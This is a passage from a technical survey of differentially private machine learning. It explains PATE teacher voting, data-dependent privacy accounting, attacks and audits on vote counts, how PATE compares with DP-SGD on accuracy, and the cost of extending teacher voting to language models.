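PATE keeps the worst-case guarantee of differential privacy but applies it to a vote instead of to training. The models that vote are called teachers, and the developer publishes only the student, a model that learns from their noisy labels. *DPlis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as exchanging one sensitivity problem for another. It is hard to bound how much one record can change a trained network, but easy to bound how much it can change a count of votes.

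### From sample-and-aggregate to PATE

Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011), in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, the full version of a 2007 conference paper, proposed a framework called sample-and-aggregate for analyses such as clustering, where nobody knows how to calculate the effect of one record. The analyst runs the analysis separately on many small random samples, then combines the results using a method whose output changes little if any one result changes. The noise added for privacy only has to be scaled to the combining step, so the analysis itself can be a black box. The answer is accurate when small samples give about the same result as the full dataset. Otherwise the answer is poor, but the privacy guarantee still holds.

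Later researchers applied the idea to classifiers. In 2016, Hamm and colleagues used separately trained models to label public data for a student, but their guarantee covered only a restricted class of students with convex losses. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) removed this restriction by limiting the number of votes and releasing only the noisy winner of each. The researchers named the method PATE. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) replaced the original Laplace noise with Gaussian noise in a voting rule called GNMax.

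1. Split the private data into parts that do not overlap.
2. Train one teacher on each part, with any learning method and no added noise.
3. Show the teachers an unlabelled public example x, and count the votes nⱼ(x) for each class j.
4. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every count, and release only the class with the highest noisy count.
5. Repeat this for a limited number of public examples, and train the student on the resulting labels.

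The student can also learn from unlabelled public examples. In the 2016 experiments on MNIST, it trained on 9,000 images, of which the teachers labelled as few as 100. It became more accurate than the teachers' vote because it learned from the unlabelled images which digits look alike.

### One record, one vote

Jane's record is in only one part of the data, so it affects only one teacher. The proof assumes nothing about how that teacher learns, and allows her record to change its vote on every query. A changed vote lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so the list of counts moves by a distance of √2. The Gaussian mechanism with this sensitivity has a Rényi divergence of

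α × (√2)²/(2σ²) = α/σ²

at order α. Picking the winner is post-processing and adds nothing.

The same bound covers replacing Jane's record if the new record goes to the same teacher. With DP-SGD, replacing a record can more than double ε. If all 20 of Jane's records go to one teacher, PATE's guarantee also covers them together at the same ε.

The way the developer splits the data among teachers matters, as does the way they choose batches in DP-SGD. If adding Jane's record moved other people's records to different teachers, many votes could change at once. Assigning each person to a teacher independently at random avoids this.

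The student learns only from public examples and noisy labels, so training it is also post-processing. Anyone can then query the student any number of times or inspect its weights without increasing ε. If users queried the teachers instead, every answer would add to ε, and the developer would eventually have to stop answering. Letting users query the teachers is an example of private prediction.

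### A vote among 250 teachers

Suppose that 250 teachers vote on an image, with 200 votes for the first class, 30 for the second and 20 for the third, and that σ = 40. One query has a Rényi divergence of at most α/1,600, and 1,000 queries have at most 0.625α. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the simple conversion gives

ε = 0.625α + 11.51/(α − 1),

which is smallest at α = 5.29, where ε is 6.0. (The exact formula for Gaussian noise lowers this to 5.0.)

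This calculation doesn't depend on the votes, so it would give the same ε for a tie. But the noise is unlikely to overturn a lead of 170 votes. The difference between two noise draws has a standard deviation of 40√2 = 56.6, so the second class overtakes the first with probability Φ(−170/56.6) = 0.0013, and the third does so with probability Φ(−180/56.6) = 0.0007. The probability q that the first class loses is therefore at most about 0.0021.

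Suppose Jane's record makes one teacher switch from the first class to the second, so the counts become 199, 31 and 20. The bound on q rises to 0.0023. The expected label is still about 99.8% likely, so an adversary who sees it learns almost nothing about Jane. A different label is about 10% more likely than before, so an adversary would learn more from it, but it hardly ever appears.

### How agreement lowers ε

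Papernot and colleagues turned this observation into what they call a data-dependent analysis. The 2018 version starts from the bound α/σ², which holds for every dataset, and uses it at high orders to limit how much a neighbouring dataset can change a very likely outcome. With the orders that Papernot and colleagues recommend, and with s = √ln(1/q), their bound on the divergence of one query simplifies to

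ln[(1 − q)A^(α − 1) + qB^(α − 1)] / (α − 1),

where

A = (1 − q) / (1 − e^(−(s − 1/σ)²)) and B = e^(2s/σ + 1/σ²).

A limits how much more likely the expected winner can be with the actual data than with a neighbouring dataset. B is the corresponding limit for the other classes, suitably averaged. In the example, s is 2.49, A is 1.0003 and B is 1.13. B is larger than A but has little effect because q multiplies it.

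At order α = 15.5, this gives a divergence of 0.00099 per query, about a tenth of the 0.0097 from α/σ². For a thousand such votes, the total is 0.99. Converting to ordinary differential privacy adds 0.79, so ε is 1.8 instead of 6.0, with the same noise and labels.

The analysis doesn't help when the teachers disagree. If the votes were 110, 100 and 40, noise would make the second class overtake the first 43% of the time. The query would then add the full α/σ² to the privacy loss, about ten times as much as the clear vote, and its label would be less trustworthy.

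Papernot and colleagues had used a similar analysis for Laplace noise in 2016. It lowered ε from about 26 to 8.19 for 1,000 labels on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and from 5.80 to 2.04 for 100 labels on MNIST.

Gaussian noise works better than Laplace noise with this analysis because it produces very large values less often. If the leading class is ahead of another by eight times the noise scale, the bounds in the two papers imply that Laplace noise overturns the result at most about once in 1,200 votes, and Gaussian noise less than once in 100 million. The difference matters most when there are many classes, since noise could push any of them past the leader.

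More teachers also help, up to a point. With 500 teachers and the same proportions, the lead in the example would be 340 votes, and the same noise would overturn it about once in a billion votes. But each teacher would have half as much data. With 250 teachers, the average teacher classified about 84% of MNIST images correctly, while their noisy vote was right 93% of the time. Once each teacher has too little data to learn the task, adding more teachers makes the vote less accurate.

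### Answering only when teachers agree

Answering a query when the teachers' vote is unclear uses more of the privacy budget, and the answer is often wrong, so it makes sense to skip such queries. The decision to skip must also be private, because it would otherwise reveal something about the private data. Confident-GNMax, a refinement that Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2018, handles each query in two stages.

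1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the highest vote count, and compare the result with a threshold T.
2. If it reaches T, run GNMax with a smaller standard deviation σ₂ and release the winner. Otherwise release no label, and the student discards the example.

One record changes the highest count by at most 1, so the check has a divergence of α/(2σ₁²). For MNIST, Papernot and colleagues used 250 teachers with T = 200, σ₁ = 150 and σ₂ = 40. With these values, the check adds α/45,000 to the total for every query, and GNMax adds at most another α/1,600 for each query that passes.

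With so much noise, the check is a rough filter. A vote passes half the time when the leading class has 200 votes, and 27% of the time when it has 110. Larger ensembles can separate clear votes from unclear ones more sharply, because the noise can be smaller relative to the counts. With 5,000 teachers, T = 3,500 and σ₁ = 1,500, a vote passes 75% of the time when the leading class has 4,500 votes, and 16% of the time when it has 2,000.

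Another variant, Interactive-GNMax, also takes the student's own predictions into account. It gets a label from the teachers only when they seem to disagree with the student. If they don't, and the student is already confident, the student trains on its own prediction, which uses no privacy budget beyond what the check uses. In experiments with this variant, choosing the queries used a third to a half of the privacy budget.

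Skipping unclear votes may disadvantage people whose records are unusual. Teachers tend to disagree about kinds of examples that few of them were trained on, so the student probably receives fewer labels for rare conditions. In this respect, the threshold resembles the filter that removes easily detected records from DP-SGD.

### Publishing an ε that depends on the data

The ε of 1.8 in the voting example is calculated from the vote counts, which depend on the private data, so publishing it could reveal something about a record. Papernot and colleagues warned in 2016 that such an ε should not be revealed, though they reported the ε values from their own experiments without adding noise.

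The obvious remedy is to add noise to ε itself. But each teacher votes on every query, so in the worst case a single record could change the privacy loss of every query. Noise large enough for that case would make the published ε useless. For most datasets the real change would be far smaller, so one could try to add only as much noise as the actual data requires.

Nissim and colleagues showed that this can fail. Suppose five people report incomes of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1,000,000. Changing any one income leaves the median at 0, so the median seems to need no noise. If one of the zeros were instead 1,000,000, the median would still be 0, but one further change could move it to 1,000,000, so the median would need enough noise to hide that change. The two datasets differ in one record, yet an adversary could tell them apart by seeing whether there was any noise.

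Their solution is to make the amount of noise change slowly from one dataset to the next. The local sensitivity LS(D) is the largest change that one record can cause in the value for dataset D. The smooth sensitivity also takes distant datasets into account, with a weight that shrinks with distance:

S(D) = max over all D′ of e^(−βk) × LS(D′),

where k is the number of records in which D and D′ differ, and β > 0 sets how fast the weight shrinks. Between neighbouring datasets, S changes by at most a factor of e^β, so the noise level no longer gives a record away. When Nissim and colleagues apply this to the incomes, both datasets get substantial noise. When PATE's teachers agree strongly, many votes would have to change before the cost of a query became sensitive to a single record. The smooth sensitivity is then small.

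Papernot and colleagues applied this method to four tasks in 2018, including Glyph, a set of about 65 million images of 150 symbols in different computer fonts. The table's third column applies the bound α/σ² only to the answered queries, so it slightly understates the privacy loss of an analysis that ignores the votes. The last column includes the privacy loss from publishing ε and gives the standard deviation of the added noise.

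| Task | Labels released | ε ignoring the votes | ε using the votes | Published ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 286 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 ± 0.4 |
| Adult census data | 524 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 ± 0.3 |
| SVHN | 3,098 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 5.5 ± 0.4 |
| Glyph | 10,762 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 ± 0.2 |

The noise is as likely to lower the published number as to raise it, so a careful developer would add a safety margin. With a margin of two standard deviations, ε for MNIST is 3.3, which is no better than the bound that ignores the teachers' votes. For Glyph, ε with the same margin is 2.6, compared with 10 when the votes are ignored. The data-dependent analysis is therefore most useful when the student needs many labels and the teachers usually agree.

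The published figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Papernot and colleagues chose some of the settings with full access to the private data and did not count this search towards ε. They suggest rules of thumb for developers who want to avoid such a search.

### What the guarantee requires

PATE doesn't need a convex loss, gradient clipping or a limit on training steps. The teachers can be neural networks, random forests or a mixture, and the training software needs no changes. PATE also works with data that is already divided. For example, each hospital can train its own teacher without sending its records to the others, although the hospitals still need a secure way to combine the teachers' votes.

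The teachers must stay secret because they are ordinary models that may have memorised their training data. A leaked teacher has no privacy guarantee, whereas a leaked DP-SGD checkpoint is already covered if the developer calculated ε by composition. The exact vote counts must also stay secret. The bound α/σ² would still hold if the developer published all the noisy counts, but the data-dependent analysis covers publishing only the winning label.

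The number of labels is limited too. *Individualized PATE* (Mühl, Rinberg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the standard method could produce only about 365 labels for MNIST and 90 for SVHN at ε = 1. When some people accepted an ε of 2 or 3, their data could be used more heavily, which raised the number of MNIST labels to between 949 and 1,894. The people who kept an ε of 1 had the same protection as before, so the extra labels came from weaker guarantees for the others.

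Finally, PATE needs public examples that resemble the private ones. It doesn't protect the public examples, because the student trains on them directly and may memorise them. In most of the experiments by Papernot and colleagues, the "public" examples came from the test half of the same dataset, so they matched the private data unusually well. A hospital might have to use scans from another country or another type of machine, and its teachers might then agree less often. DP-SGD doesn't need public examples, which matters when comparing the two methods' accuracy.

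### What repeated votes reveal

The noise that protects the training data can also expose the teachers' vote counts. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who can send the teachers the same query many times. Each answer uses fresh noise, so the winning class varies. The attacker records how often each class wins and searches for the vote counts that best fit these frequencies.

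Wang and colleagues tested this on published vote counts from 250 teachers. They limited the attacker to an ε of 1.97 for MNIST and 4.96 for SVHN, the budgets Papernot and colleagues had used to train students. On average, the attack assigned 11% of the votes to the wrong class on MNIST and 5% on SVHN.

More noise made the attack more accurate. In the example with 200, 30 and 20 votes, the two losing classes would together win only about 20 times in 10,000 queries with σ = 40, too few for a precise estimate. With σ = 100, each would win hundreds of times. With no noise, the attacker would see the same winner every time and learn nothing else about the votes.

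The counts can reveal something about the person in the query. Wang and colleagues trained 250 random forests to predict whether people in the Adult census data earned more than $50,000, without using anyone's education as an input. The models disagreed more about people with a PhD, who made up about 1% of the data. An attacker guessed "PhD" whenever less than 75% of the models agreed, and these guesses were right 75% of the time on a test set in which half the people had a PhD. In the original population, where PhDs are much rarer, they would be right only about 3% of the time. Low agreement is therefore weak evidence that any one person has a PhD, although Wang and colleagues expect more elaborate attacks to do better.

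This attack does not break the differential privacy guarantee, which protects the teachers' training data, not the people whose data is in the queries. It requires direct access to the vote, so outsiders cannot repeat a query if the developer requests one label per public example and publishes only the student. A service that answers queries from the teachers could store its first answer and return it each time, but an attacker might get around this by changing the input slightly.

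### Audits of the vote

The privacy proof covers the worst case, in which one record changes a teacher's vote on every query. *Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) tested how close real attacks come to this worst case, using 200 or 250 teachers and three kinds of attacker.

| Planted record | Queries | Leakage measured for PATE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correctly labelled | The same one, repeated | Some |
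| Mislabelled | The same one, repeated | More |
| Mislabelled | Ordinary test examples | Negligible |

The last attacker is the most relevant to a published student, because its queries resemble the ones that train the student. A mislabelled picture of a 7 may change one teacher's answer for that picture, but it rarely changes that teacher's answers for hundreds of others. Many of the queries also have a clear winning label, so one changed vote hardly matters. The attack worked better on related methods in which a planted record changes votes more predictably, such as CaPC, where the data is always divided by institution.

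A single vote reveals so little that each query required about 100 million trials, and nobody can retrain 250 teachers that often. Chadha and colleagues instead trained fewer teachers, estimated how likely each vote was, and simulated the rest. They audited each query separately in terms of Rényi divergence and added up the results. They then converted the totals to ε for readability, but warn that this conversion is not valid for lower bounds, so their plotted values are only illustrative.

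They also calculated the exact Rényi divergence for the pairs of vote counts in their attacks, and it was consistently lower than the data-dependent bound. In the voting example, directly comparing 200, 30 and 20 votes with 199, 31 and 20 gives an ε of about 1.1 for 1,000 queries, while the data-dependent bound gives 1.8. Part of the reported ε therefore comes from a loose proof. A developer can't report the smaller number, because a guarantee has to cover every neighbouring set of counts, and Chadha and colleagues found no practical way to check them all.

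It is less clear how much of the gap for ordinary queries a better proof could close. The random split makes it harder for a planted record to flip a vote, and the current proof does not account for this. But the attacks may also have been weak. Chadha and colleagues designed planted records to change many votes at once, and these did no better than simple mislabelled ones. They leave open whether a stronger attack exists.

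## When does PATE give better accuracy than DP-SGD?

PATE was more accurate than DP-SGD on the first benchmarks where researchers tried both. But those benchmarks were easy, and DP-SGD has improved a lot since then. Which method is more accurate today depends mostly on how much accuracy the teachers lose by each training on only part of the data, and on what public data the developer has.

### The first results

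Papernot and colleagues trained the students in this table. In 2016 they used Laplace noise, and in 2018 they used Gaussian noise and filtered out unclear votes. All the values of ε come from the data-dependent analysis of the votes.

| Task and year | Teachers | Labels | ε | δ | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2016 | 250 | 100 | 2.04 | 10⁻⁵ | 98.0% | 99.2% |
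| MNIST, 2018 | 250 | 286 | 1.97 | 10⁻⁵ | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN, 2016 | 250 | 1,000 | 8.19 | 10⁻⁶ | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN, 2018 | 250 | 3,098 | 4.96 | 10⁻⁶ | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Glyph, 2018 | 5,000 | 10,762 | 2.03 | 10⁻⁸ | 75.5% | 82.2% |

Abadi and colleagues had reached 97% accuracy on MNIST with DP-SGD at ε = 8, and 95% at ε = 2. For SVHN, the nearest competitor was a 2015 method by Shokri and Shmatikov with about 92% accuracy, but adding up the privacy loss of all 300,000 parameters gives an ε of more than 600,000.

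The Glyph task was meant to be closer to real use. Some of its 150 classes are much more common than others, and some of the labels are wrong. Papernot and colleagues also tried the variant that uses the student's predictions, which lowered ε to 0.84 and accuracy to 73.2%.

The comparison with DP-SGD favoured PATE in two ways. PATE's students learned from unlabelled test images, which DP-SGD did not use. PATE's ε values also came from a data-dependent analysis based on the teachers' votes, and without it the values for the 2016 students would be about three times as high.

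DP-SGD has also nearly caught up on MNIST. The small network that Modi and colleagues trained without public data reached 97.4% at ε = 2 and 98.5% at ε = 6. PATE reached 98.5% at an ε of about 3 if one ignores the votes, so it may still be ahead, but by less than about one percentage point.

### What splitting the data costs

More teachers can tolerate more noise, but each then learns from fewer records. With 50,000 records and 250 teachers, each teacher gets 200.

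To work out how many teachers a developer needs, suppose that 80% vote for the right class, the other 20% all vote for the same wrong one, and noise may change the winner of at most one vote in 1,000. For m labels at ε = 4.4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact formula for Gaussian noise gives σ = √(2m). The noise in the difference between two counts then has a standard deviation of 2√m, and the right class must lead by 3.09 times that. The table shows the results for 50,000 records, without the savings from the data-dependent analysis.

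| Labels | ε | Teachers needed | Records per teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 | 103 | 485 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 326 | 153 |
| 100 | 1 | 384 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,215 | 41 |

Each teacher therefore gets about three times as much data if the student needs only 100 labels instead of 1,000. The real trade-off is steeper than the table suggests, because teachers with less data agree less often, so the developer needs even more of them.

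On an easy task such as MNIST, 240 images per teacher are enough for an accurate vote. CIFAR-10 also has ten classes and a similar number of images, but a network learns very little from only 200 photographs of animals and vehicles. Having many classes makes the problem worse because each teacher sees fewer images of each class. ImageNet, a standard photograph dataset, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, so each of 250 teachers would get about five images per class. With more classes, noise is also more likely to lift a wrong class above the right one. The largest noise added to any wrong class averages about 1.5σ with ten classes and about 2.6σ with 150. PATE could handle the 150 classes in Glyph because the dataset had 65 million images, or about 13,000 for each of the 5,000 teachers.

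Rare groups can disappear from the vote. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 patients have a rare disease, and each patient's record goes to one of 250 teachers at random. On average, about 205 teachers get no cases of the disease, so at most 45 or so can vote for it. DP-SGD trains a single network on all 50 cases, although the noise may still hide what they have in common.

### Accuracy for small groups

In *DP-SGD vs PATE*, Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021) made one digit rare in MNIST by keeping 500 training images of the digit 8 and 5,000 of every other digit. They then trained models with DP-SGD and with PATE, using 50 teachers, at ε = 0.5, 5 and 15. PATE classified about twice as many 8s correctly as DP-SGD at the same ε. They suggest that DP-SGD's noise outweighs the few gradients from a small group at every step, whereas PATE's teachers train without noise and their different mistakes partly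 cancel out.

On SVHN, with half as many 8s as other digits, both methods classified fewer than 5% of the 8s correctly. Only the MNIST results therefore show an advantage for PATE, and PATE again had unlabelled public images that DP-SGD lacked.

PATE did best with ten teachers. With 250 teachers on MNIST, or 100 on SVHN, accuracy on the rare digit fell to almost zero. This is unsurprising for MNIST, because each of the 250 teachers gets only two 8s. But by the calculation above, ten teachers that always agree could reliably label only two images at ε = 4.4, so the number of teachers that is best for a small group may be far too low for useful privacy.

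Medical data often has both small groups and hard tasks. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, reviewed 74 studies, most of them about DP-SGD. Accuracy often held up on well-structured imaging tasks but fell sharply under strict privacy for complex or under-represented kinds of data. Some demographic groups lost more accuracy than others, and most of the studies did not check for this. The review also cites a comparison in which PATE often worked better than DP-SGD for training image generators, as long as the private data was easy to divide.

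### What theory says about voting

Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta gave accuracy guarantees for this kind of voting in *Model-Agnostic Private Learning* (2018). Their method treats the teachers' learning algorithm as a black box and uses almost no privacy budget on queries where the teachers clearly agree. We can roughly estimate how much data voting needs when some rule in a known class labels every example correctly. Let d be the class's VC dimension, a measure of how complicated its rules can be, and let a be the acceptable error rate.

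1. The student needs about d/a labelled examples.
2. To answer m queries, the ensemble needs about √m/ε teachers. With m = d/a, that is √(d/a)/ε.
3. Each teacher needs about d/a records of its own.

Multiplying the last two gives a total of about (d/a)^(3/2)/ε records, compared with d/a without privacy, ignoring constants and logarithms. For d = 10, a = 0.1 and ε = 1, this is 1,000 records instead of 100. Halving the error rate a takes 2.8 times as much data with voting and twice as much without privacy.

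Voting can fail when no rule fits the data perfectly, which is usually the case with real data. Suppose two rules are equally accurate but disagree on 20% of inputs. Small differences between the teachers' data determine which rule each teacher learns, so the vote on those inputs splits roughly in half, however much data there is. Each resulting label is close to random and also uses the most privacy budget.

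Liu, Zhu and colleagues explained in *Revisiting Model-Agnostic Private Learning* (2020) why PATE often works anyway. They assume that few inputs are truly ambiguous (the Tsybakov noise condition). Well-trained teachers then agree on most inputs, even if the original labels contain errors, so the student learns from labels that follow an almost perfect rule. PATE therefore suits tasks with clear answers, and pretrained teachers help because they reach those answers from fewer records.

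The case for voting is weaker if the developer skips the student and lets users query the teachers directly. This is a form of private prediction, which has to divide its privacy budget among all the queries. In *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020), van der Maaten and Hannun compared private prediction methods with private training and found private training more accurate in a wide range of settings.

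### How DP-SGD improved

The largest gains for DP-SGD came from changes to the training recipe. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022), De and colleagues used a large network and very large batches, and averaged the gradients of shifted and flipped copies of each image before clipping. Each image still contributes only one clipped gradient, so the copies make that gradient more informative without adding to its sensitivity.

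*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) lists De and colleagues' best results on CIFAR-10 without public data, at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 65.9% | 73.5% | 78.8% | 81.4% |

The same kind of network exceeds 95% accuracy without privacy. Earlier private networks were much less accurate. One with a specially chosen activation function reached only 66.2% at ε = 7.53, about what De and colleagues achieved at ε = 2.

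Large batches help because the noise needed for a given ε grows more slowly than the batch does. Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, compared batch sizes on CIFAR-10 using a network of two million parameters, trained for 80 passes over the data. Without privacy, the best batch size was at most 256, depending on the optimizer. At ε = 8, it was between 5,000 and 10,000.

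Muon is a recent optimizer that adjusts each matrix of updates so that all its main directions have equal strength. DP-Muon clips gradients and adds noise exactly as DP-SGD does, then applies this adjustment as post-processing, so ε stays the same. Clipping mainly shortens the average gradient, and Muon's adjustment doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so the two should work well together. In experiments, DP-Muon had the lowest average test loss at every batch size but one. However, the differences between optimizers exceeded one standard deviation only at the smallest and largest batch sizes, 64 and 25,000. Choosing the right batch size mattered much more than choosing Muon.

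Changing the shape of the noise helps even less. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested a family of distributions that includes the Laplace, the Gaussian and many in between. The Gaussian was close to the best choice for both PATE and DP-SGD, and tuning the shape brought almost no gain in accuracy.

Adding noise to fewer parameters may help more when training starts from scratch. Zhang and Xie (2026), in *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?*, first train the whole network privately for a short time, then use the noisy gradients to pick the parameters that matter most. The remaining steps update and add noise to only those parameters. This reduces the error if the discarded part of the gradient is smaller than the noise that would have been added to it. In one measurement, a tenth of the parameters accounted for 86.4% of the gradient's squared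 length. On eye scans for diabetic retinopathy, the method also detected some of the rare cases that ordinary DP-SGD missed. It doesn't need public data, so it can be used where PATE can't.

### What Google's keyboard uses

Correlated noise, which partly cancels over later steps, is already used at large scale. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Google uses to train language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, which it announced in October 2026. Phones upload encrypted training data, and only approved programs on protected servers can decrypt it. Outsiders can inspect these programs to check that they add the promised noise.

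Google's earlier system also used correlated noise, but phones joined a round of training whenever they were available. The new system collects the data first, so it can space out each phone's contributions. In one English model, 11.8 million uploads were enough for about 1,800 rounds of 6,500 phones each, so no phone contributed more than three times in 5,000 rounds. Under the old system, a phone could contribute up to eight times. The noise multiplier needed for the same privacy guarantee fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

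In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model from the new system matched the existing model on typing speed and on how often people changed the suggestions, with a privacy budget a third as large. Daly and colleagues state the budget as a number ρ such that the Rényi divergence of order α is at most ρα, and they report a ρ of 0.215 instead of 0.641. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the simple conversion gives an ε of about 4.7 instead of 8.3. Both guarantees protect a whole device rather than a single sentence.

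Google's result shows that a close relative of DP-SGD can serve millions of people with a single-digit ε, but not that PATE would have done worse, because Google did not test PATE. Most of the latest improvement came from better scheduling, which depends on the security of the servers' hardware. The models are also small, with at most ten million parameters.

### Giving both methods the same public data

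PATE needs public inputs to train its student, so a fair comparison should let DP-SGD use them too, for example to pretrain the network. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) collects published results that show how much this matters. The table gives some of its figures for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Public data | ε | Accuracy |
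|---|---|---|---|
| Private fine-tuning | ImageNet | 1 | 96.7% |
| Private fine-tuning | Images generated by random processes | 1 | 72.3% |
| DP-SGD, automated search for a network | None | 3 | 68.3% |
| Teacher and student | Unlabelled part of CIFAR-10 | 2.92 | 70.8% |
| Private fine-tuning | Part of CIFAR-10 | 3.51 | 67.0% |

A variant of the teacher-student method by Zhu and colleagues is more accurate than DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 when its public data is part of CIFAR-10 itself. The private images nearest to a query vote on its label, so the method doesn't need to split the data. But its lead over DP-SGD trained without public data is only 2.5 points, and the two methods use different networks. Pretraining on ImageNet affects accuracy far more than the choice between voting and noisy gradients.

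Pretraining should help PATE as well. A teacher that already recognises shapes and textures may need only 200 records to learn a new task, and a pretrained student needs fewer labels. But pretrained features also make a private linear classifier accurate, so they don't by themselves give PATE an advantage. PATE is more likely to beat DP-SGD when the pretrained model is strong enough that teachers trained on few records agree, and the student needs only a few hundred labels.

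### Are web data public?

Developers can pretrain on ImageNet or web text to improve accuracy only if they may treat that data as needing no privacy protection. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini disputed that assumption in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2022). The person in a downloadable photograph may not have agreed to its use in a model. Someone may have posted it for friends, or without asking the person. A model can memorise such data during pretraining, and calling the finished model "private" could then mislead people and undermine trust in differential privacy.

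They also doubted that the benchmarks measure the right thing. ImageNet contains many photographs of the same kinds of animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10, so 96.7% accuracy is little evidence of how well a model would do on hospital scans that look like nothing on the web. Their last objection was that the largest pretrained models run only on powerful servers, so a user may have to send private data to another company to benefit from them.

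One answer is that the hospital still keeps its promise to its patients, because private fine-tuning limits what the model reveals about their records. The people in the pretraining data are no worse off if the pretrained model was already available to everyone. This seems right, but the developer has to say exactly whose data the ε covers, and the argument doesn't apply to pretraining on private collections. For example, one of the best ImageNet results in Bao and Bindschaedler's survey, 81.7% at ε = 4, relied on JFT-300M, an internal Google dataset.

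Other researchers have tried to remove the problem. In 2023, Yu and colleagues pretrained an image model called ViP on web images, protecting those images with differential privacy at ε = 8. Its features were about as good as those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, so the protection reduced accuracy a lot. Pretraining on images generated by random processes uses nobody's data, and it gave the 72.3% in the table, about 16 points above De and colleagues' result at the same ε.

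Researchers also disagree about how often suitable public data exists. Papernot and colleagues expected in 2016 that needing public data would not limit PATE much, and pointed to public medical datasets. Zhang and Xie argue that such data is routinely unavailable for clinical records, rare diseases and financial data. Uniyal and colleagues give the example of patient notes that no hospital has released, which would rule PATE out.

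### Protecting only the labels or only the inputs

Some methods reach much higher accuracy by protecting only part of each record. If the inputs are public, the developer can randomise the labels once, before training. With ten classes and ε = 1, each label stays correct with probability e/(e + 9), or 23%, and otherwise changes to one of the nine wrong classes. Training can then run for any length of time without raising ε. This may suit an advertiser who knows which adverts people saw and wants to hide which ones they clicked on. It would not hide that a particular patient's scan was in a hospital's data.

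Rao and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which the labels are public and only the inputs need protection. Their method, published in July 2026, replaces the network's predicted probabilities with random ones that are only slightly biased towards the prediction, then computes the loss from those. On CIFAR-10 it reaches 88.6% accuracy at ε = 8 and 82.96% at ε = 1, compared with 56.4% for DP-SGD at ε = 1. The fairer comparison is with an earlier method that also protects only inputs, which reaches 78.37% at ε = 4, compared with 88.17% for theirs.

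Even if the guarantee holds, it is weaker than those of DP-SGD and PATE, which protect the whole record. For many patients, the diagnosis is the sensitive part of the record.

The guarantee also looks doubtful. Rao and colleagues' proof treats the whole gradient calculation as post-processing of the random probabilities, but that calculation uses the private inputs again. In a network whose first layer multiplies each pixel by its own weight, the update to a weight is an error signal times the pixel's brightness. Suppose Jane's scan is the only one in which a certain corner pixel isn't black. The weight for that pixel then changes only if her scan was in a batch, however random the error signal is. An attacker who knows the starting weights can see from the final model whether that weight changed. DP-SGD prevents this by adding noise to every weight's update.

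### Do reported gains hold up?

Bao and Bindschaedler tested 11 recent methods for private image classification, each of which had claimed the best results at the time. They reproduced all 11 results in the original settings. When they changed the dataset or the network, only seven methods fully kept their advantage.

The methods that failed often came from papers that reported a single run, tested few tasks or did not check which part of the method caused the gain. Private training makes such mistakes more likely because its noise adds to the usual variation between runs. A pass over the data can also take 10 to 30 times as long as in ordinary training, which discourages repeat runs. Bao and Bindschaedler recommend running the new and old methods in matched pairs and testing whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain.

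By this standard, the evidence on DP-Muon is too weak to prefer it for CIFAR-10, since it comes from three runs per setting and most differences are within the noise. Uniyal and colleagues ran each model five times, but they used only two digit datasets and gave PATE and DP-SGD different public data. A more convincing test of PATE would give both methods the same pretrained network, unlabelled images and tuning effort, on several datasets that include a hard task and a small group.

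## Does teacher voting work for language models?

The students in the PATE image experiments needed between 100 and about 11,000 votes, each among at most 150 classes. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. If an ensemble of teachers wrote text this way, every token would need its own vote. With GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that many researchers use for such experiments, each vote would be among 50,257 possible tokens.

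With so many options, noise causes more errors. The largest noise added to any wrong token averages about 4.2σ, compared with 1.5σ for ten classes. Well-trained teachers also disagree more often, because a sentence can continue in many ways. After "The patient complained of", "pain", "fever" and "nausea" are all reasonable. PATE releases only the token with the most votes after noise is added, and always choosing the most likely token produces poor text. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani found that this makes GPT-2 repeat itself in loops, with or without privacy. Over 256 tokens, GPT-2 scored 0.83 on a measure of repeated three-token phrases, compared with 0.05 for human text.

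The teachers are also large. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide to private synthetic data, estimates that PATE-style text generation requires loading more than 30 models at the same time.

### What a 100-token answer costs

Suppose that releasing one token has ε = 0.1. The table applies the sharper form of advanced composition at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Text released | Tokens | ε |
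|---|---|---|
| One answer | 100 | 5.3 |
| Ten answers | 1,000 | 20.2 |
| A hundred answers | 10,000 | 98 |

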